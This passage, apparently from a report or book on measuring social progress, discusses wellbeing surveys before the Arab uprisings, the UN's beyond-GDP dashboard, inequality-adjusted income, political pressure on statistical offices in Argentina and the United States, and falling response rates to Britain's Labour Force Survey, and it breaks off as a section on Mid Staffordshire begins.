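### Egypt and Tunisia before the uprisings

Protesters brought down Tunisia's president in January 2011 and Egypt's in February. Between those events, Clifton and Morales's *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains* compared GDP with results from the Gallup World Poll, in which respondents rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Gallup counts people as "thriving" if they rate their present life at 7 or higher and expect at least an 8 in five years. The table adds GDP figures from USSEE's *Growth of GDP and Discontent in Egypt and Tunisia* and the earlier Tunisian rating from National Review.

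| | Egypt | Tunisia |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per head, 2005 | $4,762 | $7,182 |
| GDP per head, 2010 | $6,367 | $9,489 |
| Share thriving, earlier year | 29% (2005) | 24% (2008) |
| Share thriving, 2010 | 12% | 14% |

GDP per head rose by about a third in both countries. Some of this is probably inflation, because real growth of a third in five years would be nearly 6% a year per person, faster than either country grew. The falls in the last two rows are too large to be explained by sampling error. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people a year in each country before 2009 and about 2,000 afterwards, which gives a margin of error of a few percentage points.

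Egyptians' average rating of their present lives fell from 5.5 in 2007 to 4.6 in 2010, according to *Unhappy Development* (Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues, 2018). The share of Egyptians classed as "thriving" also fell, though that measure depends partly on hopes for the future, and the share of people above a threshold can exaggerate a change, as school pass rates do. HuffPost's *Egyptian, Tunisian Well-Being Dropped As GDP Rose* dates the largest drop in the share thriving to 2007–2008. By late 2010, Gallup found that the share was about as low in Egypt as in Yemen or the Palestinian Territories, where GDP per head was less than half of Egypt's.

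Many other indicators looked healthy too. Extreme poverty was low and falling in most of the region, more children were in school and fewer were dying. Gallup later pointed out that Tunisia had climbed from 40th to 32nd in the World Economic Forum's competitiveness ranking in one year. Tunisia also ranked 118th of 177 countries on an index of failing states, which put it among the more stable. But some figures were worrying. The region had the highest unemployment in the developing world, and Tunisia's score on a well-known corruption index had worsened from 5.2 to 4.3 over the decade. The standard indicators therefore missed less than advocates of wellbeing surveys sometimes claim.

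Arampatzi and colleagues analysed the answers of 25,244 people in ten Middle Eastern and North African countries in 2009 and 2010 to find out what lay behind the ratings. They estimated how much lower people with a given complaint rated their lives than otherwise similar people without it. The difference was 1.24 points for dissatisfaction with one's standard of living, 0.34 for unemployment, 0.22 for believing that hard work did not get people ahead, and 0.08 for believing that government corruption was widespread. Dissatisfaction with personal freedom made no clear difference after the researchers accounted for the other complaints.

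The largest of these numbers is the least informative, because people who are unhappy with life in general tend to be unhappy with their standard of living too. The researchers tried to separate cause from effect with a statistical technique, but it relied on patterns in the same survey answers. Their comparison with the protesters' grievances is also weaker than they suggest. In the 2012–2014 Arab Barometer survey, 64% of respondents named the fight against corruption as one of the three main reasons for the uprisings, slightly more than named the economy, yet beliefs about government corruption were only weakly linked to life ratings. Respondents were also explaining the uprisings after they had happened.

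The analysis is more useful for explaining the change from one year to the next. Between 2009 and 2010 the average rating fell by 0.555 points in Egypt, Syria, Tunisia and Yemen. Arampatzi and colleagues attribute over 60% of the fall to worse circumstances, mainly greater dissatisfaction with living standards, followed by lower incomes and higher unemployment. So people were reporting lower incomes while GDP per head was growing. The survey may partly have detected a gap between national output and household income, which a good income survey could also have found. The usual poverty statistics were less helpful because they relied on household spending, which can rise just because food costs more.

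Public services had drifted much as the American schools had. Enrolment rose, but teachers were often absent and pupils learned little, so many families paid for private lessons or schools. A life rating can reflect that kind of loss even if nobody thought to ask about absent teachers. People living under a dictatorship can also rate their lives safely. Only 0.27% of the people in the survey did not rate their lives, whereas 9.1% did not answer the question about government corruption.

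### The objection from hindsight

Anyone who looks back after a revolution will find some indicator that moved beforehand. A chart published by the World Bank shows most Arab countries growing richer and less happy between 2005 and 2010, but most of them had no revolution. Happiness did fall more steeply where the uprisings were most intense. Across all ten countries, it fell by 0.275 points between 2009 and 2010. If every respondent counts equally, that implies a fall of only about 0.1 points in the six countries outside the group with the most intense uprisings.

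Large protests eventually reached Algeria, Lebanon and Iraq, according to Brookings' *Why are people protesting*. This is weak support for the surveys, because a warning that has a decade to come true almost certainly will.

Witte, Burger and Ianchovichina (2020), in *Subjective Well‐Being and Peaceful Uprisings*, looked for the same link in 119 countries from 2007 to 2014. They found that dissatisfaction with life made peaceful uprisings more likely, but not violent ones, even after controlling for the usual objective measures. This answers the charge that Gallup picked two convenient countries, although the period includes the Arab uprisings, which may account for much of the result.

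A link of this kind can be real and still produce mostly false alarms, because uprisings are rare. In an invented example, 20 uprisings occur in 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), and a sharp fall in life ratings comes before 12 of them. If similar falls also occur in 150 of the other 980 country-years, only 12 of the 162 falls, about 7%, came before an uprising. Real falls without uprisings are easy to find. Life satisfaction in China declined during the 1990s while the economy grew very quickly. The fall of 0.81 points among young Americans, Canadians, Australians and New Zealanders was nearly as large as the one in Egypt, but no uprising followed.

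A wellbeing survey should be judged on whether it tracks how people's lives are going, not on whether it predicts revolutions. Arampatzi and colleagues note that dissatisfied people usually act only when they see a chance of change. If Egyptians' lives were getting worse in 2008, the survey was right to show a fall, whether or not an uprising followed. The uprisings give some independent evidence that the discontent was genuine, but they can't show how often such surveys give false alarms. A more practical problem is that Gallup collected the Egyptian figures year by year but published this comparison only after the Tunisian president had fled.

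### The Easterlin paradox

A survey can also fail in the opposite way, by staying flat while lives improve. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer Americans, yet average happiness had not risen with average income since the 1940s. One explanation of this *Easterlin paradox* is that people judge their incomes against other people's, so nobody gains when everyone's income doubles. GDP growth in rich countries would then be a long-running case of metric drift. Another explanation is that lives did improve and the survey failed to register the improvement, in which case the survey is a poor check on GDP.

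Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that there was no Easterlin paradox to explain. Using surveys from many more countries, they found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with life. A given percentage difference in income was associated with about the same difference in satisfaction between countries as within them. If people cared only about their income relative to their compatriots, the differences between countries should have been much smaller. Stevenson and Wolfers also found that satisfaction had risen with income in much of Europe, though not in the United States, and that Japan's flat satisfaction trend was partly the result of changes to the survey questions.

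Easterlin replied that his critics had confused the short-term relationship between income and happiness with the long-term one. Happiness falls with income in recessions and rises with it in recoveries, but he maintained that over ten years or more, happiness did not rise more in countries with faster growth. China became one of his main examples. Its income per head multiplied between 1990 and 2010, yet satisfaction fell and then only partly recovered. He and his colleagues linked this to unemployment and the loss of the old social safety net.

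The argument has lasted so long because the expected effect is small compared with sampling error. Suppose Stevenson and Wolfers are right that each doubling of income adds 0.5 points on the ladder. Ten years of growth at 2% raises income by 22%, or 0.29 of a doubling, which should add about 0.14 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of a change between two samples of 1,000 people is 2 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.09. The effect of a decade of normal growth would therefore be hard to distinguish from zero in any one country. Researchers have to pool many countries or wait several decades, by which time the survey question has usually changed.

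Neither side's theory would predict what happened in Egypt. On the same assumption, growth of a third should have raised ratings by about 0.2 points, and on Easterlin's view it should have left them roughly unchanged, but they fell by 0.9 points in three years. Several studies cited by Arampatzi and colleagues, including one by Stevenson and Wolfers, have found that, at a given level of income, people in fast-growing economies are less happy on average than people in slow-growing ones, perhaps because rapid growth disrupts lives or benefits only a few. Whatever the explanation, the Easterlin debate gives little reason to dismiss a large, sudden fall. It gives much more reason to be cautious about flat ratings, which we would expect to see if people were doing no better while every institution reported progress.

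### Whether a 6 still means a 6

People's ideas of the best and worst possible life, the two ends of the ladder, may change over time. A woman might rate her life at 6 in both 2005 and 2025. If she has got used to better conditions and feels no better, the unchanged rating is correct. But if she feels much better and now has a higher standard for a 10, the rating doesn't show the improvement.

One way to separate the two is to ask her in 2025 how she would rate her life in 2005. If she now gives it a 4, she thinks her life has improved by 2 points. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2025) used old American surveys that had asked people to rate both their present and past lives. After correcting for changes in how people used the scale, they concluded that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, roughly in line with the country's economic and social progress.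 If they are right, the American exception largely disappears, and the surveys have understated improvement for decades.

The correction depends on memory, which has biases of its own. Prati and Senik found in earlier work that people who are happy now tend to exaggerate how much their lives have improved. Other economists ask every respondent to rate the same thing, such as the life of an imaginary person, to see who uses the scale generously. Repeating such questions for many years would reveal a change in standards without relying on memory, but few national surveys have asked them over a long period.

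Earlier questions in a survey can also change the answers to later ones. The economist Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives more than half a point lower when Gallup's interviewers had just asked them about politics. That difference is as large as the one-year fall in the four Arab countries. Keeping a question's wording the same is therefore not enough to make its results comparable over time.

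Averaging happiness ratings also treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8, which may be wrong. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that stretching one end of the scale can reverse many published comparisons of average happiness. Critics answered that some of the necessary stretching is implausible. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) also found that people's ratings of their jobs, homes and relationships predict whether they will leave them, and that the chance of leaving falls fairly evenly with each step up the scale, which suggests that the ratings are meaningful.

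This evidence supports treating a large fall in life satisfaction over a few years as a warning, provided the questionnaire stays the same. A change in the standards people use to rate their lives could in principle also explain a fall in Egypt. Young Egyptians had more education than their parents and expected better jobs, so they may have given the same life a lower rating. But a graduate who cannot find the work she trained for is really disappointed, and most people would not want statisticians to adjust the data to remove that disappointment.

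### The UN's 31 indicators

In the 2024 Pact for the Future, the members of the United Nations asked for a small set of indicators to complement GDP. In May 2026, an independent group led by the economists Nora Lustig and Kaushik Basu proposed such a set, a dashboard with four components, in the United Nations' *Counting What Counts*.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict; greenhouse gas emissions; violence by partners |
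| Current wellbeing | 14 | Household disposable income; life satisfaction; loneliness; homicide |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality; wealth share of the richest 1%; poverty |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Years of life lost to early death; trust in other people; natural resources |

Nearly half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets UN members set for 2030, which means many countries already collect them. Eight rely on people's own reports of matters such as discrimination, safety and trust, which makes the dashboard partly independent of the records of the institutions involved.

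The earlier cases suggest what the dashboard might detect. Years of life lost would have been a better guide to the American opioid deaths than total mortality. If the cut-off is 75, a death at 50 counts as 25 lost years, while a death at 80 counts as none. But the rise would still have been hard to see without a breakdown by race. The experts want governments to publish breakdowns by age, sex, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. Without them, the fall in young people's wellbeing would also be hard to see on the dashboard. If under-25s are a seventh of the people surveyed, a fall of 0.81 points among them lowers the national average by only about 0.12.

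The list of 31 indicators would probably have missed the growth of fraud in England and Wales. Its two indicators of security are the homicide rate and the proportion of people who feel safe walking alone after dark. The homicide rate is a good check on violence, but neither indicator would change much if more passwords were stolen. Any list of this length will have similar gaps, and the experts acknowledge several, including mental health and the unequal effects of digital technology.

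The more immediate problem is that the data are late and incomplete. Figures for several of the dashboard's indicators currently appear two to four years late on average, although *Counting what counts*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), promotes the dashboard as ready for immediate use. With a delay of three years, Egypt's life rating for 2010 would have come out in 2013. The indicator of violence by partners covers nearly 80% of countries but only for 2018, so it can't yet show a trend. Even for the best-established tier, an indicator needs regular data from only half the world's countries and half the population of each region. Life satisfaction is in the second tier, where indicators have accepted methods but many countries don't survey them regularly.

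### Adjusting income for inequality

The experts concede that a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall. A headline index could, but only by assigning a weight to each part. After long discussion, the group could not agree on an index and offered two illustrations instead.

The simpler option starts with household disposable income per head and raises or lowers it according to how unequal the country is. Countries would be compared with a fixed reference level, the global median in some base year. The experts describe the method only in words, and one simple formula that fits their description is:

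adjusted income = Y × (1 − I) ÷ (1 − R)

Here Y is average income, I is the country's score on an inequality measure that runs from 0 to 1, and R is the reference level. The formula leaves average income unchanged when I equals R. The experts list several possible measures for I. One is the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one person has all the income. Another is the share of all income that goes to the richest 1%.

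Take two invented countries, Aland and Beland, each with 100 people and an average income of $20,000.

| | Aland | Beland |
|---|---|---|
| Income of each of the poorest 50 | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Income of each of the next 49 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Income of the richest person | $420,000 | $180,000 |
| Gini index | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Share of the richest 1% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Adjusted income, Gini (R = 0.35) | $21,600 | $19,600 |
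| Adjusted income, richest 1% (R = 0.15) | $18,600 | $21,400 |

With the Gini index, Aland's adjusted income is 20,000 × 0.702 ÷ 0.65 = $21,600, and Aland is ahead by $2,000. With the share of the richest 1%, Aland's adjusted income is 20,000 × 0.79 ÷ 0.85 = $18,600, and Beland is ahead by $2,800. The reversal comes entirely from the choice of inequality measure, because the reference level scales both countries equally and so does not affect their order.

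Both rankings are correct. The poorest half are much better off in Aland and the next 49 people are much better off in Beland, but the share of the richest 1% doesn't depend on how everyone else divides the remaining income. Someone who cares most about poverty will prefer the Gini result here, and someone who fears the political power of great fortunes may prefer the other. A government that could choose the measure after seeing its own figures could choose the result it wanted, so the measure would have to be chosen beforehand and kept fixed.

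The experts' second option starts with the same adjusted income and reduces it for poor results in health, the environment and perhaps other areas, but only when a country falls short of a benchmark such as the median. A rich country's health results could therefore worsen for years without lowering its score, as long as they stayed above the benchmark, and the measure would miss that drift.

Someone must also decide how much income a year of healthy life is worth. The UN's Human Development Index gives equal weight to income, health and education, a choice the experts call transparent but essentially arbitrary. An alternative is to estimate from survey data how strongly each area is linked to life satisfaction, and weight it accordingly. The index would then be open to the same doubts as life satisfaction itself, including that people may get used to pollution or poor health and stop rating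 their lives lower because of it.

### Britain's quarterly measures

Britain already publishes wellbeing figures often enough to act on. The Office for National Statistics updates 59 measures every year and seven headline measures every quarter, without combining them into an index. The latest results are in its *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being*, dated 18 September 2026.

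Real GDP per head and the share of energy from low-carbon sources had both risen over the short and long term. Fewer people reported low life satisfaction than five years earlier. Trust in other people was broadly stable, and about one person in four still trusted the government. But people's ratings of their own health had worsened, and the proportion of young people not in education, employment or training had risen.

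Such a system should pick up this kind of divergence. GDP figures alone would not show that health or young people's prospects were getting worse. But official statistics on young people out of work and education had existed for years, as had survey questions about health. The bulletin makes the contrast harder to ignore by putting these figures next to GDP, but it does not uncover a harm that nobody had noticed. The victim survey in England and Wales did more when it exposed a fault in the police figures that the police had not acknowledged.

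The five-year comparison also needs care because the earlier period includes quarters affected by the pandemic. Many people were isolated or unable to work normally then, so a later fall in the share reporting low life satisfaction could be a recovery rather than a lasting improvement. GDP per head also started from a low level. The measures that got worse even from this poor starting point deserve more attention, though the bulletin does not identify the cause. Waiting lists, an ageing population and greater willingness to report illness could all affect how people rate their health, and each would call for a different response.

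Britain tracks low life satisfaction, which would reveal a small group becoming miserable while most people did better, a change that an average could hide. But this measure would miss a decline from 8 to 6 across the whole population.

### What the UN has still to settle

The expert group's 31 indicators are still a proposal in late 2026 and do not bind any government. The group was due to present its recommendations during the General Assembly session that ended in September 2026, as a basis for later negotiations between member states. The experts want those negotiations to produce common norms for measuring progress, and they have asked governments to set up national versions of the dashboard by 2027. Annual UN assessments of all countries would start from 2027, and a scientific committee could continue the work on a headline index.

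Earlier attempts to move beyond GDP had little political effect, which the experts blame partly on weak incentives. They want governments to use the dashboard in their budgets and international lenders to use it when allocating cheap loans. More money would then depend on the dashboard's figures, which have few consequences today.

The United Nations group also wants the indicators to be "country-owned", with each national statistical office in charge of compiling its own. This makes agreement more likely, and statistical offices have the staff and legal powers to run large surveys. But each government would then pay for, and might be able to influence, the figures by which others judge it. Because governments may have a conflict of interest over human rights, governance, environmental justice and inequality, the group asks universities and civil society to produce their own analyses of these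 areas.

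## Statistical offices in Argentina and the United States

The statistics a government compiles about its own performance are a useful check on it only if politicians cannot manipulate them. Several kinds of protection make manipulation harder, but a politician who wants better numbers can try to weaken any of them.

### What keeps an office independent

The most visible protection is the set of rules on who appoints and dismisses the agency's head. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes monthly figures on jobs and prices. The president nominates its commissioner for a four-year term and the Senate must confirm the choice, as Smith explains in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*. The commissioner is the bureau's only political appointee, and according to Straight Arrow, career statisticians collect and process the data without the commissioner's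 involvement. But a fixed term gives little protection if the president can end it early.

Who sees the figures before publication also matters. A minister who learns of a bad number a day early can prepare a rebuttal or press the office to review it. In the United States, the president's economic advisers receive the jobs report the day before its release. In 2017, Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers its figures before publication.

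A statistical office that controls its own methods can set them in advance and publish them, so that outsiders notice any change. American rules give statistical agencies this control, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered its two statistical agencies to stop using some techniques for protecting people's privacy, such as adding random noise to the data. In *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association, Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) think the order undermines the agencies' legal authority. The order concerned confidentiality, not the results, but the department may try to dictate other methods too.

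Budget cuts are the slowest form of pressure on a statistical office. The BLS has lost about a fifth of its purchasing power since 2009, under governments of both parties, and the administration asked Congress to cut its budget by another 5.7% for 2027. Such cuts can leave an office unable to measure things it used to measure, though they don't alter any figure.

### Argentina's price index

Argentina's statistics institute, INDEC, was part of the economy ministry and had little formal protection from political interference. In early 2007, with inflation rising and a presidential election due in October, the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index. She had refused to give Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, the confidential list of shops where INDEC collected prices. Moreno was responsible for holding prices down, so the index measured his performance.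 The government also had a financial motive to keep the index low, because payments on much of its debt rose with the index.

Over the following years, official inflation stayed near 10% while shoppers, unions and private economists thought it was at least twice that. Some provincial statistical offices, which Moreno did not control, kept reporting much higher inflation. INDEC staff protested publicly, and many lost their jobs.

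The economist Alberto Cavallo checked Argentina's official price index without needing access to INDEC. His software visited a large supermarket's website every day and recorded the price of each product. He averaged the price changes within each category of goods, then combined the categories using the official index's weights. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he reported that online prices in Argentina rose by about 20% a year from October 2007 to March 2011, compared with about 8% in the official index.

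One supermarket is a narrow sample because it leaves out rent and services such as haircuts and bus rides, and people who buy groceries online tend to be richer than average. Cavallo addressed this by applying the same method to the largest supermarket in each of Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where the online index stayed close to official inflation. If the method generally exaggerated inflation, it should have done so there too. Something specific to Argentine supermarkets could still explain part of the gap, but hardly a difference of 12 percentage points a year.

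The error compounds over time and spreads to other indicators. Over three and a half years, prices rise by 31% at 8% a year and by 89% at 20% a year. A worker whose pay rose by 60% in that time would seem 22% better off at the official rate of 8%, but at 20% the pay would buy about 15% less. Understated inflation also makes real GDP growth look faster and poverty look lower, so a single false index can make a set of indicators appear healthy.

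In 2011 Moreno's department began fining private consultancies that published their own inflation estimates, typically 500,000 pesos each, or more than $100,000 at the time. Opposition members of Congress, whom the law protected from such penalties, then collected the consultants' estimates and published the average every month. For 2012 this average was 25.6% and INDEC's figure was 10.8%. The department could not fine Cavallo for his index, since he worked at an American university and needed only a public website.

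The International Monetary Fund requires its members to supply accurate data. In February 2013 it censured Argentina over its inflation and GDP figures, the first time it had censured any country. By then, six years after the intervention at INDEC and long after Cavallo had begun publishing his results, few people doubted that the official figures were wrong. The censure added a deadline and the threat of further sanctions, which could eventually have included expulsion.

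INDEC introduced a new national price index in 2014, and its first monthly figures were much closer to the private estimates. But the government had stopped publishing the poverty rate after reporting 4.7% for the first half of 2013. Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and appointed Jorge Todesca, whose consultancy was among those Moreno had fined, to run INDEC. Todesca suspended the price index for several months while staff rebuilt it, and the IMF lifted its censure in November 2016.

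After its reform, INDEC published very different numbers. It put poverty at 32.2% in the second quarter of 2016, compared with an earlier official figure of 4.7%, although a new method and a recession account for part of the difference. INDEC had originally reported that the economy grew by 0.9% in 2009, but it later revised this to a fall of 5.9%. Prices that nobody recorded honestly at the time are harder to reconstruct, and INDEC still advises caution with its figures for January 2007 to December 2015.

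### Checking growth from space

Scraping websites works for prices in countries with online shops. For GDP, Luis Martínez used the light that satellites record at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), he tests whether the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, using data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

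Suppose that night-time light increases by 10% in both a democracy and an autocracy, and that the democracy reports 2% growth while the autocracy reports 2.7%. If light has the same relationship to true growth in both countries, and the democracy reports honestly, the autocracy has overstated its growth by 35% of the true rate (2.7 ÷ 2 = 1.35). This is roughly Martínez's estimate for the most authoritarian governments. At that rate of overstatement, a government would report true growth of 3% a year as 4.05%. After twenty years, the economy would have grown by 81%, but the reported figures would add up to growth of about 121%.

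Martínez compares each country's light with its own light over time, because the level of light depends on climate, geography and how people live. He also removes changes that affect all countries in the same year, such as the replacement of an ageing satellite.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that growth in autocracies produces less light. An economy that grows by pumping oil may not need many more street lamps, and the older satellites could not detect further brightening in city centres that were already very bright. Martínez tested many such differences, including the structure of the economy, urbanisation and the quality of statistical offices, and the gap remained, though he could not test differences that nobody has measured.

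His better answer is that the gap appears where governments have a motive to exaggerate. Very poor countries can get cheap loans from the World Bank only while their reported income stays below a limit, which gives them a reason not to overstate growth. The excess growth in autocracies appears mainly after a country loses eligibility. It is also concentrated in the parts of GDP that depend most on the government's own information, such as public spending and investment. A difference in street lighting alone would not easily produce either pattern.

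The 35% is an average over many governments, and light is too noisy a measure to show that any one of them misreported. Cavallo's method is much better for checking a single government because it measures the same thing as the official index, and does so daily.

### The dismissal of the US commissioner

The BLS estimates employment by asking a large sample of employers how many people are on their payrolls. Many employers answer late, so the BLS revises each month's figure twice, and once a year it corrects the series against tax records that cover nearly all employees. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak hiring for July and cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He wrote that the figures were "RIGGED" to make him look bad, and that she had also faked figures before the 2024 election to help his opponent,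 Kamala Harris.

He offered no evidence for either claim. His examples from 2024 were two overstatements of job growth, of 818,000 and 112,000. The bureau itself had published both corrections before the election, the second only four days before. Anyone faking the figures to help Harris would have had a strong reason to delay those corrections. The revision of 258,000 was large but had precedents. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) ranks it 28th among 482 revisions since 1985.

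In May 2026 Kathy Utgoff and Erica Groshen, former commissioners who had served under presidents of different parties, told Straight Arrow that the data had never been rigged. Groshen belongs to a group of former officials and experienced users who watch the figures for signs of tampering and keep in touch with bureau staff. The group had found no such signs. Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's Analytics, agreed. Utgoff thought that the staff "would revolt" if anyone tried to rig the data. INDEC's staff did protest, which helped to alert the public but did not stop the falsification, so the effectiveness of staff resistance also depends on whether a government can replace the people who object.

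The bureau has still published bad news. In *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, Mutikani (2026) points to job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026 and to a jump in inflation. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports a loss of 6,000 jobs in a month when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, along with downward revisions of 78,000 for the two months before. These figures are evidence against crude manipulation, but not against small distortions. INDEC, after all, reported inflation of 8%, not zero. The annual comparison with tax records is a better test, because employers file those records with the states, not the bureau.

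Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. He then nominated Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 on 7 August 2026, in a single vote on dozens of nominees. Hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that led Trump to fire McEntarfer. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change of method and that the bureau will announce it in advance, along with the research behind it.

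Groshen welcomed the appointment but worries about the staff below him. The administration is removing job protection from federal employees whose work influences policy, and she fears it will count statisticians among them. By July 2026 it had applied the change to some statisticians in the White House budget office, but Pierson and colleagues knew of no case at the BLS.

### What trust is worth

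Bloom and Groshen, with Duncan Hobbs and Michael Strain, tried to estimate the economic damage. They started from an index of economic policy uncertainty based on the number of newspaper articles that use certain terms. Its average rose 126.8 points, from 251.2 in the week before the dismissal to 378.0 in the week that began with it.

Other news had contributed to the rise. They used past jobs reports to estimate how much the revisions alone would have added, and subtracting that left 118.4 points. A Federal Reserve governor had also resigned that day. To allow for this and other news, they searched Google News for articles from that week containing the word "uncertainty". Of the 253 they found, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau, so they attributed 18.6% of the remaining rise, or 22.0 points, to the dismissal.

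An older model, which Bloom had helped to build, links a rise of 90 points lasting a month to a 1.1% fall in industrial production. Applying that percentage to annual GDP of $31,098 billion, and scaling it from a month to a week, gives:

loss = (22.0 ÷ 90) × 1.1% × $31,098 billion × (12 ÷ 52) ≈ $19.3 billion

The bureau's budget was $704 million, so the loss was about $27 per dollar of budget, which Bloom and colleagues round to "about $25".

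The result depends heavily on the intermediate steps. Comparing only the articles about McEntarfer with those about the Federal Reserve governor would have made her share 70% and the loss about $104 per dollar. The loss could also be smaller, because industrial production swings more than the rest of the economy. The same model links the 90-point rise to a fall of only 0.35% in employment, and if GDP fell by that percentage instead, the loss would be about $9 per dollar. The 1.1% is also the largest monthly fall in the model, yet the calculation applies it to a full year's output.

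Dividing the $19.3 billion by the bureau's budget is even more misleading. The figure is an estimate of what one dismissal cost, and the dismissal was not a budget cut, so it does not show what an extra dollar for the bureau would buy. Groshen is a former commissioner, McEntarfer commented on the paper, and Bloom and colleagues issued it without peer review. Bloom and colleagues consider the estimate conservative because the public never completely lost faith in the bureau's figures and because the calculation leaves out many of those figures' benefits. They may well be right, but the calculation supports the modest claim that attacking a statistical office has a cost better than it supports any particular number.

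### Losing staff and answers

*Falsification* means that someone changes a figure to get the result they want. *Decay* means that an office loses the staff, money or survey responses it needs to measure something well. Falsification usually shifts the figures in the government's favor, while decay can shift them either way. So far, the American evidence points to decay.

Pierson and colleagues report that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) shrank by 20.5%, from 2,321 employees in 2024 to 1,846 in July 2026. Twelve of its 36 leadership posts were vacant. All eleven federal statistical agencies with available figures had lost staff, from 14% at the least affected to 88% at the education statistics office. Seven agencies were hiring again, but new recruits don't replace the experience of those who left.

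The losses have begun to affect the data. The BLS now collects fewer prices for its consumer index and has stopped publishing about 350 producer price series. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 kept interviewers from asking people about their work in October, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month, the first such gap in the bureau's history. Mutikani notes that monthly inflation rates for October and November are missing too. John Sabelhaus, a former Federal Reserve statistician, worries that the government may one day deliberately stop publishing inconvenient data, as Argentina did with its poverty rate.

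Fewer people are answering federal surveys, too. The response rate for the household survey behind the unemployment rate fell to 64% in November 2025, the lowest on record. Only 38% of farmers answered the Agriculture Department's planting survey in March 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, and the chair of the department's statistics board blamed a loss of trust. The share of American adults who trust federal statistics fell from 57% to 52% between June and September 2025. Declining data quality and distrust can worsen each other, because late or missing answers lead to larger revisions, and Trump presented a large revision as proof of rigging.

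The Agriculture Department plans to send its June acreage survey to about 35% more farmers. A larger sample reduces random error, but not the bias that arises if farmers who refuse to answer differ from those who respond.

### Britain's Labour Force Survey

Britain's unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, in which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) interviews a sample of households about their work. In 1993, 79% of those approached took part. The response rate was 36% before the pandemic and 17.4% at its lowest point in 2023, according to Civil Service World's *ONS efforts to transform Labour Force Survey hit staff wellbeing*. HR Magazine's *ONS delays new labour force survey* cites a lower figure of 14.6% from the Financial Times. One cause of the decline was the move from face-to-face to telephone interviews in 2020, which also changed who responded.

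An invented example shows how this can distort the employment rate. In a population where 75% of adults have jobs, 16% of those with jobs and 20% of those without answer a survey. Out of every 10,000 adults approached, 1,200 workers and 500 others take part. The survey's employment rate is therefore 1,200 ÷ 1,700, or 70.6%, which is 4.4 points too low. If the workers' response rate rises to 20% the next year, the survey gives the correct 75%, and employment appears to have jumped by 4.4 points although the true rate hasn't changed. Statisticians can reduce the error by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, such as the young, but not if the workers who answer differ from those who don't in ways the weights leave out.

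Published margins of error do not include this kind of mistake. Even at its low point in mid-2023, the survey had about 44,000 responses. A simple random sample of that size would have a standard error of only about 0.2 percentage points on an employment rate of 75%.

In October 2023 the ONS suspended the estimates because it judged them no longer reliable enough. On the day they were due, it published only three experimental figures derived from tax and benefit records. The Institute for Employment Studies' *October Labour Market Statistics* (2023) explained that the institute could not produce its usual analysis without data on different groups. There is no sign that anyone intended this loss of detail, though it might have suited a government that wanted to hide bad news. The ONS had disclosed the problem itself, and publications based on the survey later lost their status as accredited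 statistics.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) brought back face-to-face interviews for the Labour Force Survey and enlarged the sample. The ONS reported 75,757 responses for July to September 2025, still 8,305 fewer than in late 2019. It is also building a mainly online replacement, which risks machine-written answers. An assessment in July 2026 found that the replacement was not ready, and McKeown and Lambert (2026), in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, expect the switch in 2027.

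The recovery in survey responses has made past trends harder to interpret, because the people who came back may differ from those who kept answering. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, September 2026) describes an attempt to measure this by linking survey answers to the tax authority's payroll records. The work is at an early stage, and the official figures don't yet use it. For now, the ONS advises people to consult administrative data when judging changes in employment.

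FE News' *ONS Labour Market November 2026* (2026) reports that the employment rate in the household survey rose by 0.4 percentage points in the year to July–September 2026, while the number of employees on payrolls fell by 90,000. Both could be true, since payrolls leave out the self-employed. But the ONS warned that part of the survey's improvement over the latest quarter, when unemployment fell to 4.6%, came from replacing one group of households with another that happened to have more people in work. Payroll records don't have this problem, but they cannot replace the survey, because only an interview can establish whether someone missing from a payroll is looking for work, studying, retired or self-employed.

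## Audits across institutions in England and Wales

Even an honest statistical office only publishes figures. Other bodies have to act on them, and when several share that job, each may leave it to another. This happened at Mid Staffordshire, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that ran the hospital in Stafford. On 1 February 2008 it became a foundation trust, a status that gave well-run hospitals more control over their money and management. At the time, staff were leaving some patients in soiled bedding and without help to eat or drink, and some were so thirsty that they drank water from flower vases.

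### What each body watched

Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into the trust. The second, which reported in February 2013, examined why the organisations around the hospital had done so little.

| Body | What it mainly watched | Why it missed the neglect |
|---|---|---|
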